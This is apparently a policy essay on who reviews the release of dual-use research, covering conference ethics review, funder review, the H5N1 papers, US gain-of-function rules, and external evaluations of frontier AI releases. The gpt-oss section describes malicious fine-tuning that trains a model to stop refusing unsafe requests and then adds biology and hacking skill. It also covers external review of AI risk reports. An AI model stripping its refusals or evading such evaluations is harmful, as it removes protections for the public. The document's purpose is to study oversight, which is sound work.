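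The process was not much more orderly the following year. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report 419 flagged papers in the main track, of which 103 had no apparent ethical issue. Reviewers had flagged more than 112 papers without giving any explanation. In the separate track for datasets and benchmarks, the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four papers and justified this in writing, but the chairs of that track made the final decision.

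### What changed in the papers

Ethics reviewers changed many more papers than they stopped, mostly by getting authors to add text. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. Two-thirds of the reviews recommended adding material and 6% recommended removing some. About half asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and about a quarter asked for something closer to a fix. All authors who replied agreed to at least some of the suggestions.

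Shevlane read the reviews of 14 papers and gives the example of a team that developed a way to identify people from their behaviour and tested it on how they played chess. The chairs noted that the same method might work elsewhere and made acceptance conditional on a fuller discussion. The paper's introduction had implied that chess was a test case for general identification tools. The team added a section arguing that researchers should study identification in a harmless setting like chess, to understand the risks before anyone built something similar for a more dangerous one. NeurIPS accepted the paper. Shevlane calls the new argument a "post hoc justification", and it clearly is one, since the team added it after doing the research and published the same method.

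In another case, a reviewer objected that a paper on steering the output of language models was too optimistic about using AI against misleading content. The reviewer called the problem "extremely complex" and "socio-technical", and recommended that the authors adopt the review's wording. They did, and the paper was accepted. Later readers of that passage would be reading the reviewer's opinion, but might reasonably take it for the authors'.

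Bengio and colleagues report that reviewers sometimes recommended more substantial changes, such as new experiments, a different dataset or limits on distributing code and data. Limiting distribution is a release decision, but the organisers do not say how often authors followed that recommendation. Another common complaint was that researchers had attacked a publicly deployed system without properly telling its operators before publication. Reviewers could make specific requests in these cases because computer security already had rules for disclosure.

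None of this evidence would show whether writing a statement led a researcher to drop a project or leave out its most dangerous experiment. The three studies analysed text, mostly from accepted papers, and the ethics reviews of 215 rejected papers from 2021 are not public. Authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers in 2021, compared with 20% of all submissions, but this difference may not reflect deterrence. Reviewers also flagged papers they disliked for other reasons, and authors withdraw weak papers more often anyway. To find out whether statements change what is published, someone would have to compare early drafts with final versions, or ask authors what they had abandoned.

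### Why conferences are badly placed to control release

Shevlane thinks the process became a way of educating researchers because peer review was never designed to control dangerous technology. One difficulty is that conferences judge one paper at a time. Most papers at NeurIPS slightly improve a general method, which may end up in thousands of applications or none. An author therefore can't say much about the paper's effect on society, and any danger comes from many such papers together.

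Authors also have a strong incentive to write bland statements, because a reviewer who disagrees with their opinion on an ethical question can only hurt the paper's chances of acceptance. One researcher told Shevlane that people therefore kept to uncontroversial subjects such as climate change and unemployment. Several others expected lawyers and publicity staff to check statements by company researchers.

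A submission to ICLR 2022, another large machine learning conference, originally said that its work addressed a problem relevant to building artificial general intelligence, and that such a system might escape human control. A reviewer complained that this lacked nuance and asked for a discussion of the particular paper's implications. The revised paper replaced the passage with a statement that its authors could not foresee any negative social impact. The reviewer's concern about relevance was reasonable, but the revision told readers less about what the authors feared.

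The power to reject is also too blunt. If reviewers turned down every paper that made AI considerably more capable, they would reject much of the best work at the conference, and its members would not accept that. In practice, NeurIPS needs a standard of risk that nearly every paper can meet. Reviewers therefore concentrate on faults that authors can fix, such as a missing paragraph or incomplete details about the treatment of monkeys in an experiment. Even when an objection succeeds, it does not bind the people who use the work. In one case the chair required a warning that a method for reconstructing medical scans needed further study before doctors used it, but a company could still build a product from the paper without doing that study.

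OpenAI submitted the GPT-3 paper to NeurIPS in the first year that the conference required impact statements. OpenAI's staff had worried enough about the paper to delay it, and they gave it the longest impact statement at the conference. NeurIPS gave it a Best Paper award. Rejecting it would have achieved little, because OpenAI had already put it online. The NeurIPS paper template still has a setting for versions that authors post themselves. A conference that wanted to control release would have to review work before authors posted it.

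NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from experience. It says that a conference programme committee "is not the best group" to ensure that research meets ethical standards, and that as much of the review as possible should happen before submission. It reports that reviewers referred 8% of main-track submissions to the ethics committee, and that the chairs found it hard to make ethical decisions at the last minute.

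The statements may still be useful. One researcher who defended them on Twitter conceded that a single paper might be the wrong scale for thinking about social impact, but worried that most people would never consider social impact unless it was part of the scientific process. The statements may have gradually changed how researchers think, which Shevlane did not try to measure. That would be a real benefit, though a separate one from keeping a dangerous model off the internet.

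### The checklist in 2026

NeurIPS still requires the checklist and rejects papers without it before review. Authors don't need a separate section on broader impact. One checklist question covers safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. This is closer to a release rationale than anything in the 2020 rule, because it concerns what authors plan to release. But authors judge for themselves whether the risk is high, and can answer that the question does not apply if they think it isn't.

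In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that people who release dual-use models should provide safeguards for controlled use, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. That would do little to stop someone willing to lie. NeurIPS also says that researchers who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. It refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, but this rule excludes almost no dual-use work, because a dual-use result also has a legitimate purpose. Penalties can be as serious as revoking a paper's publication, though by then anyone may have copied the model.

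Researchers can take sensible precautions in an experiment without settling whether the materials it produces are safe to release. In *DIBench*, Hu, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents that operate phone apps would pick a product because an attacker had planted deceptive text or images on the screen. They built 36,672 test cases. For ethical reasons, they edited saved screenshots instead of uploading this material to real shopping or travel platforms, which protected the platforms' customers and merchants during the study. The team also releases detailed annotations of where the deceptive content goes, so that others can repeat the tests. The precautions taken during the study don't settle whether those annotations would help defenders more than attackers.

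Publishing the answers would at least let outsiders check them against what authors released. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, would print each accepted paper's completed checklist as an appendix, where readers can see careless answers. Checklists for rejected papers remain private, so the appendices will again leave out the papers that reviewers stopped.

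### When authors must justify withholding

Computer security conferences put more of the burden of justification on authors who withhold something. USENIX Security, one of the main ones, requires each paper to discuss ethics, but it also expects authors to share their code and data and to justify anything they keep back. This makes scientific sense because other researchers can't properly check a result without that material. It also prevents authors from using danger as an excuse to hide weak work.

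NeurIPS has a milder version of the same rule. Authors whose submitted code can't run on its own must explain why, and the handbook's examples of reasons include special hardware and proprietary software but not danger. An author may therefore have to explain why code is incomplete, but not why complete code is safe to publish. A better rule would require a reason in both cases whenever the material could do serious harm. NeurIPS already forbids reviewers to share submitted code, so authors could still show it to them and publish only the safe parts.

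Journals can go further than conferences because their editors have more time and can negotiate over a single paper. In 2003 the editors of leading scientific journals, including *Science* and *Nature*, agreed that they should ask for changes to a paper, or refuse it, if the potential harm of publishing outweighed the benefit to society. This test is much more direct than asking whether the authors have reflected enough. But known refusals on these grounds are very rare, and the journals eventually published both H5N1 papers.

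An older scheme dealt with researchers' incentives more cleverly. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb, and persuaded colleagues in the United States to hold back their results on nuclear fission. As Shevlane recounts, they would send new papers to the journal *Physical Review*, which would record the date it received them and publish them later. Scientists could prove they had made a discovery first without revealing it. An AI conference could offer the same thing today, and a published hash of each paper would make the date easy to check. Szilard's scheme failed when a French team published the key result in *Nature*, because a journal can hold back only the papers that scientists send to it.

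## Can funders and institutions check a release before the research is done?

Funders and universities see a proposal while the researchers still need money or permission, whereas journal editors see a dangerous result only after somebody has produced it. Funders and universities could ask what the project will release and to whom, and hold back the money until they get a good answer. At American universities, the rules for research ethics boards usually prevent them from asking this.

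### What ethics boards leave out

Under the Common Rule, the US federal regulation that governs Institutional Review Boards (IRBs), researchers cannot begin collecting data from people until an IRB approves the study. The system grew out of abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades to see how the disease progressed.

That power covers only risks to the people in the study. A team that trains a model on existing data may have no participants, and many IRBs then decline to review the project. Even when there are participants, under the Common Rule the board should leave aside what might eventually happen when people use the findings, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page. An IRB could therefore check that a team recording volunteers' voices stores the recordings safely, but not consider whether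 criminals will use the resulting voice-cloning model for fraud.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because almost any knowledge can do harm eventually, and a board that could refuse research on that ground could refuse nearly anything. But the exclusion also affects what researchers think about. In Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the bioethicist David Magnus recalls a project on wearable robots whose team had thought carefully about the risks to its volunteers but had not considered the privacy problems that might arise once people wore the devices outside the laboratory.

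### Stanford's condition on grant money

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began in 2020 as an attempt to fill this gap. Its founders had no authority over AI research, so they relied on that of a funder, the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Applicants for HAI grants must submit a statement, often about a page long, on the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also explain how they will address those risks. HAI first judges the proposals on merit, then sends the ones it wants to fund to a panel of academics from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. At least two panellists comment on each proposal. If they have concerns, the researchers must reply, and HAI holds the grant until the exchange is finished.

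Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that in the first year, some early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. They had already decided what they wanted to build, so they tended to give reasons that defended it. The organisers then changed the form to require applicants to state a general principle for reducing each risk and show how their own design followed it.

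The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and three of them had to do so more than once. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several. The panel had no veto, since HAI kept the final decision, but in practice it could delay the money.

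Two of the cases show how much a panel would accept. One team planned to build models that interpret satellite and other remote images for environmental work. The team acknowledged that authoritarian states might use the models for surveillance, but argued that such states already had the data to build their own. The panellists noticed that this marginal-risk argument relied on an unproven assumption about what those states would find useful. They suggested gathering evidence on existing surveillance, but let the project proceed without requiring a reply.

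Another team wanted to detect stress in office workers. The panel asked which features would stop employers from abusing the system, and the team mainly explained how it would protect its data. After more discussion, the team promised to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. An employer could still copy the method and leave those features out.

### Did the exchange change the research?

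Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 smaller projects and got answers from 23 projects. The journal version, *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), reports that 58% of respondents felt the process had influenced their project's design (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%) and that all were willing to go through it again (87% to 100%). The percentages fit 15 people out of 26, so a few projects must have sent more than one answer. If the process had influenced nobody at the 12 projects that did not reply, the share influenced would be about 40%.

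Interviews with 16 researchers from 15 of the projects help explain what "influenced" meant. Four named something concrete they had changed. One team was thinking of reorganising its whole project around privacy, and another researcher changed how the project handled privacy and dual use. Six expected the process to affect their work later, and five thought it had changed nothing. The last had already collected the data that worried the panel, so even a review tied to funding came too late for that project.

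The researchers were reporting on themselves after receiving the money, and to a university that plainly hoped the process had worked. The study had no comparison group of similar projects that skipped the review, and nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand. Some had applied to this programme because it included the review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge these limits. The limits do not undermine the four concrete changes, which are better evidence than the 58%, but they make it impossible to say how many would have happened without the review.

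Writing the statement might help even before anyone replies to it. One engineer explained that the team knew the panel would read its statement and did not want to look foolish, so it spent two hours thinking up bad uses for its own technology. Most NeurIPS authors spent less than two hours on their impact statements, but timing may matter more than effort, since this team could still change its plans.

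Stanford expanded the process but does not seem to have repeated the test. In a submission to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reports that the process has covered more than 160 proposals, over 250 researchers and $67 million in funding. Deliberate misuse came up as a risk in 61% of HAI projects. These figures show that a funder can run such a review for years and that dual use is a common problem in academic AI, but not how many projects changed.

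The submission describes one project that raised a release problem. Researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised, with the help of an example on the form, that someone could use it to find poisons. They offered to publicise the intended uses and to monitor how people used the tool. The panel thought these safeguards were too weak for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The team then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel. This led the ESR to develop a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. The review changed the team's plans for safeguards, but Stanford HAI doesn't report what the team eventually released, so it's unclear whether the review changed the release.

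Most of the surveyed researchers thought the panel should be able to reject proposals, though many of those interviewed wanted rejection to come only after repeated attempts to fix the problem. Some engineers feared that a panel would block research into dangers that needed studying. A medical researcher argued that the panel had a weaker claim to authority than an IRB, because an IRB gets into trouble if it approves harmful experiments and the panel would face no such consequences.

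Europe has had a larger system for longer. Under Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme from 2014 to 2020, ethics experts checked grant proposals for problems including dual use and misuse. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* found that about 5% of proposals for individual fellowships needed a further ethics check, and that the share was about twice as high in two other grant schemes. Procedures differed considerably between schemes, but the study had no outcome data to show which worked better.

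### The H5N1 papers

Biologists have much more experience with dual-use review than AI researchers, but in their best-known case the research began without an early check. By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wanted to know whether it could become more contagious. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each team produced an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research.

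In 2007 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had proposed a system for spotting such projects early, but the government had not put it into effect. The board therefore reviewed the papers in late 2011, after Fouchier had sent his to *Science* and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta that September. In December the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. It wanted the full results to go only to people who needed them, such as health officials watching for dangerous mutations in wild birds.

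The journals were willing to consider this if the government could find a way to get the details to those people. That was difficult because nobody had a system for deciding which of the world's flu scientists qualified, and export and freedom of information laws complicated sharing the papers in confidence. The arrangement IBBIS now runs for the redesigned toxins would have helped, but it did not exist yet.

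In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In February the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, many of them flu specialists. They concluded that publishing both papers in full after a delay would do more for public health than publishing parts of them.

The US board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The board said that the revised papers did not appear to give information that would immediately enable someone to misuse the research, and that it had heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help with surveillance. Fouchier had also made it clearer that his virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air, as many people had thought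 it did. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained afterwards that the meeting had been one-sided and that the government had arranged it to produce this result.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, with the methods and mutations included. The Dutch government was the only reviewer with a legal veto over publication, which few people had expected. It insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his revised paper to an American journal. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April.

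The review therefore delayed the papers by several months and made them clearer about the risks and benefits, but it did not keep the methods secret. The board's first judgement may still have been right despite its later reversal, because partial publication was no longer practical and the board had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The viruses also already existed, and could have escaped from a laboratory whatever was decided about publication.

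The largest effect was on later research. On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the US government issued its first policy requiring agencies to look for dual-use risks in the life-science projects they funded. In 2014 the government gave universities a formal role in the process.

### Who has to notice the danger?

The American rules have changed twice since 2024. In May 2024, the government combined its earlier policies into one, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Under NIH's plan for applying it, researchers would flag a project that might qualify, and a committee at their institution would decide whether it belonged in either of two categories: dual-use research of concern (Category 1) or work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic (Category 2). COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the policy "vastly expands" the number of agents and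 experiments that needed review.

The policy barely came into use. On 5 May 2025, a day before it took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the order targeted work that makes pathogens more dangerous. Two days later, NIH withdrew its plans for the 2024 policy in its *Implementation Update* and stopped accepting applications for such work. In June it ordered existing projects suspended. NIH had used its strongest power as a funder, but not very precisely. About half of the 40 paused projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute.

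The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July and came more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, if this could have serious consequences for society. Research that only might produce such an outcome can go ahead after review.

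| Stage | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying | Lead researcher | States in writing whether the project is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research |
| If it might | Researcher and a committee of at least five people at the institution | Write a risk-benefit analysis, and later a full assessment and a plan to prevent prohibited work |
| Before an award | A single federal review body | Makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days; the funding agency decides |
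| Every year | The institution's committee | Checks that the researcher is following the plan and that it is still adequate |
| If the work may have become prohibited | Lead researcher | Stops immediately and reports it within 24 hours |

The funder can refuse an award, cancel an existing one and bar a researcher or institution from federal life-science funding for up to five years. That is much more than any conference can do, and a funding ban would hurt even a researcher who has already spent the original grant.

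The whole process still depends on the first step. The researcher is best placed to know whether a "no" is true, but giving that answer avoids months of review and a possible refusal. The federal body may audit no more than a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Funding agencies must also look for risks that applicants missed, but they know less about each project than the applicant does.

The threat of a five-year ban might make researchers err towards "yes", or avoid the subject. The US health agency ASPR describes the policy as "a single, clear standard". Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, told reporters that it could be both too lax and too strict. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University expected it to chill all research on infectious disease. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’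 gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease.

The institutional committees may also struggle to assess the harms they have to consider, which include damage to trade, farming and national security, because their members must be experts in the life sciences. Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025), in *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, propose assessing the consequences for society in layers. They draw on their experience of an earlier federal review, whose board came from several disciplines and included a bioethicist. The new federal body will include specialists in ethics, security and public health, but apart from its audits of "no" answers, it will review only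 projects that someone has already identified as risky.

The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance and institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspensions remain in force until the guidance and the review system are in place. Nobody yet knows how often the new reviewers will change a project.

### Models that design organisms

The 2026 policy mostly does not restrict AI models. It does not prohibit "purely computational" research, including developing software that designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a government list. The policy does apply to a federally funded laboratory's proposal to make what the software designs. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will also convene a group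 to monitor AI in biology. Monitoring is much weaker than review. The 2024 policy had at least encouraged institutions to oversee risky computational work voluntarily.

There is a case for reviewing only laboratory work, since a design on a computer can't infect anyone, most biological models are useful and harmless, and reviewing all of them would overwhelm the committees. But this limit works only if the person who makes the organism is subject to the policy. A university team could publish the weights of a model that designs pathogens, and somebody with no federal grant could use it. The Evo 2 team chose to leave dangerous viruses out of its training data, but this policy would not have required it to.

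The policy recognises information hazards, which are risks from the spread of true information. Researchers must consider these risks when they assess a project, and their safeguards may include warning journals before submitting a paper. A funder can therefore attach conditions to publication as well as to experiments, although the government only suggests that journal editors "could consider" stricter review. A similar condition in an AI grant could require the team to get approval before publishing weights, which would make review of the release decision binding.

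### Groups that restrict their own results

Some AI safety groups have written rules of this kind for themselves. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to publish them, usually because it expected a particular benefit to safety. This reversed the field's custom by requiring MIRI's researchers to justify release instead of withholding.

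Connor Leahy, who kept his copy of GPT-2 private after talking to a MIRI researcher, later co-founded the London company Conjecture. In July 2022, Conjecture published its internal policy on information hazards, which was meant mainly to avoid speeding up the development of very powerful AI. The policy sorted information into secret, private and public, according to who was allowed to know it. A team that classifies a project as secret at the start can limit who learns about it, whereas by the time of a review at publication, many colleagues may already know.

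But secrecy also excludes people who might notice mistakes. In 2020 MIRI reported that its private research had made too little progress and that it was changing direction. Outsiders could not examine most of that work, so they could not learn from its failure or judge whether publishing it would have been dangerous. Secrecy also makes these policies hard to evaluate, because when a group withholds a result and nothing bad happens, outsiders cannot tell whether the result was dangerous or merely uninteresting.

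When a group publishes its policy, as Conjecture did, outsiders can criticise the policy but can't check how the group applies it. A funder could check this in confidence. The philanthropists who pay for much AI safety research could adopt Stanford's condition without new legislation, since they need only delay a payment. They could also ask for a short record of what a group withheld and why, and have someone outside the group read a sample.

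### Reviewing before anyone knows the result

The one serious weakness of early review is that nobody knows yet what the research will find. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in 1980. A technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects, and hard to change by the time they understand them. The Stanford panel could ask for a different design, which took only another page of writing, but it had only a proposal to go on. The biosecurity board knew exactly what the flu researchers had done, but by then the viruses existed and other scientists had heard about them.

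Predicting the risks of a release early is particularly difficult in AI because a model's abilities often become clear only after training. A panel reviewing a plan in 2024 to train a better coding model could have predicted that the model would be somewhat better at hacking, but could hardly have known whether it would find unknown flaws in every major operating system. If the panel had refused every project that might lead to that ability, it would have refused most research on coding.

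Funders would do better to use their early leverage to secure a later review. The 2026 policy does this with its rule that researchers must stop and report within 24 hours, since they accept this condition for re-evaluation before they have a result to protect. An AI funder could name a test in the grant agreement and require the team to keep the weights private and return to the panel if the model scores above a certain level. It could hold back the last part of the grant until then. Stanford planned a milder check, a brief update in each project's annual report.

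This works only if somebody runs the test and reports the result honestly, when the researchers most want to publish. The final payment may also be small compared with the value of a famous paper, so the threat of losing future funding matters more. University scientists will usually take that threat seriously because they apply for grants throughout their careers, but it doesn't apply to a company that trains a frontier model with its own money.

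## Have reviewers changed AI developers' own release decisions?

When a company pays for its own frontier model, its staff and the outsiders it invites review its release decisions. Both groups have changed how developers test models and report the results, but it is hard to find a release that a reviewer clearly altered.

### From test results to approval

Under version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in early 2026, specialists test a model and write up their findings, and other staff comment on the draft. A named executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then decides whether to accept the conclusions. Anthropic publishes them in a risk report, a written assessment of the overall danger from its models, given its safeguards. Staff who comment on a draft can't overrule the officer, but the board could, as any board can overrule an executive.

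Anthropic publishes risk reports periodically, not with each model. It published one in February 2026 and another in August. If it releases a "significantly more capable" model between reports, its policy requires it to "publish a discussion" of how the model changes the earlier analysis, according to the Mythos Preview system card. The rule doesn't give anyone the power to block the release.

Outsiders have only a small formal role. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of Anthropic's directors, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude may well catch mistakes in a document of nearly 200 pages, but a review by Anthropic's own model is not an independent assessment of how dangerous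 the company's models are.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, reviews test results and recommends safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, the company's leaders can accept or reject those recommendations. A board committee oversees the leaders, and the board can reverse their decision.

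### The gpt-oss review

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it tried to estimate how dangerous the larger model could become if someone retrained it to do harm, because it could not recall the weights once they were public. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls such retraining malicious fine-tuning.

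The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it stopped refusing them. They then trained one version on biology, using web browsing and data from human experts, and another on hacking exercises in which the model had to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string. They were imitating an attacker with technical skill, a large computing budget and training software as good as OpenAI's. They compared the results with OpenAI's danger thresholds and with other open models.

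OpenAI asked three outside parties to review this method: METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models; SecureBio, which works on biosecurity; and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They received transcripts of tests, details of the training data and an early draft of the paper, whose preliminary results came from a different model, o4-mini. They also had a one-hour question session with the researchers.

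METR's review had a narrow scope. According to METR (2025), OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned testing methods, were relevant to catastrophic risk and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider an attacker with more resources than the one in the tests, or a start-up that retrained the model for legitimate biology and then publicly released the stronger version.

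OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations. It acted on nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent, but only two of the other ten. METR submitted 17 of the 22. OpenAI counted nine of those as adopted, while METR counted eight as implemented and one as partly addressed.

The two accounts are slightly inconsistent. METR marked six of its recommendations as urgent, which leaves six urgent ones from the other reviewers, but they submitted only five recommendations in total. OpenAI presumably grouped or labelled some of them differently. The discrepancy is small, but it shows why a reviewer should publish its own count.

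Several of the changes made the tests more demanding. METR was especially concerned about ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions in which the model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. METR therefore asked for extra checks on it and for training data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI added procedures with deliberate errors to the training data. It also corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance, and wrote a new test from procedures not available online.

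OpenAI explained its refusal of three urgent recommendations:

- **Run every test several times and keep the best answers.** OpenAI had done this in some tests and expected little gain from repeating the rest.
- **Drop ProtocolQA from the danger thresholds, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly.** OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same warning, and that wider changes to its criteria were outside the scope of this release.
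- **Measure how much an attacker could gain by using an open model for the questions that closed models refuse.** OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless substitute questions in its tests, so the comparison would reveal little.

The first two reasons are fairly convincing. The third explains why OpenAI's existing questions could not measure this gain, but not why the gain would be unimportant. An attacker might want an open model mainly for the requests that a closed model would refuse, so the recommendation addressed a large part of the marginal risk.

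### The thresholds METR could not see

METR's most important unmet request was that OpenAI state clearly what score would put a model in its "High" category. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for models at that level.

| Biology test | Expert scores for comparison | Results of the models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Average: 40% | All above |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80th percentile: 63%; consensus: 80% | All above the first, none above the second |
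| ProtocolQA | Median: 42%; consensus: 54% | All below both |
| TroubleshootingBench (the new test) | 80th percentile: 36.4% | All below |

On the tacit-knowledge test, the models beat the 80th-percentile expert, the indicative threshold OpenAI used on the new test, and fell short only of the consensus score. Whether gpt-oss matched the experts therefore depended on which tests counted and which expert score OpenAI chose for each.

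OpenAI told METR that it made these judgements through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, the company replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR therefore could not check whether OpenAI had set sensible thresholds in advance and followed them.

The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the maliciously trained versions of gpt-oss did not reach the High category in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI then asked whether publishing the weights would make open models considerably more dangerous in biology. An outside assessment by SecureBio was less reassuring. It found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model available at the time.

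Two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. The comparison was cautious in one respect, because on at least one test the rivals had neither malicious training nor web browsing. But OpenAI's own staff ran it, and the rival releases had raised the baseline partway through the work. Without those releases, the Safety Advisory Group might have had to decide what to do about SecureBio's result.

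In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI credits the reviewers with changes to the final malicious fine-tuning process. The reviewers also improved the paper and made the results easier to check. Their effect on the release is much less clear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch in July 2025 to allow more safety tests, and the reviewers' recommendations may have contributed to the delay. But METR does not claim to have influenced the timing, and OpenAI published both models in full.

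### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments, usually after the company had released the models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and completed a report on the model's potential for sabotage on 11 February. METR (2026) reviewed that version of the report and another it received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to publish similar revisions. The review appeared on 12 March, five weeks after customers began using the model.

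Anthropic's February risk report argued that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating AI research was low. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* allowed for the expected changes but still objected that people give poorly calibrated answers to surveys of the kind Anthropic had used as evidence. It also objected that AI might greatly speed up research, and so create risks, long before it could do the research alone.

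METR had improved the argument about Opus 4.6, but the updated review applied only to that model and weaker ones. By then, Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's most dangerous model. The company's staff had been using the far stronger Mythos Preview for more than two months, and its partners had had access for a month.

The August risk report led to a sharper disagreement about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the relevant threshold in the July version of the policy. Anthropic crosses it when it observes or expects its progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI.

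In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic sounded less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

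Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, so it had not stated something it believed to be false, but it had left out the uncertainty. This mattered because the threshold was itself a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

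METR published its own estimate on the same day, 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's main index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

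Those figures are too uncertain to show that Anthropic had crossed a precise line, but they do show that "not yet" was more definite than the evidence allowed. METR could point this out only because it had seen the company's internal documents.

### What Anthropic redacted

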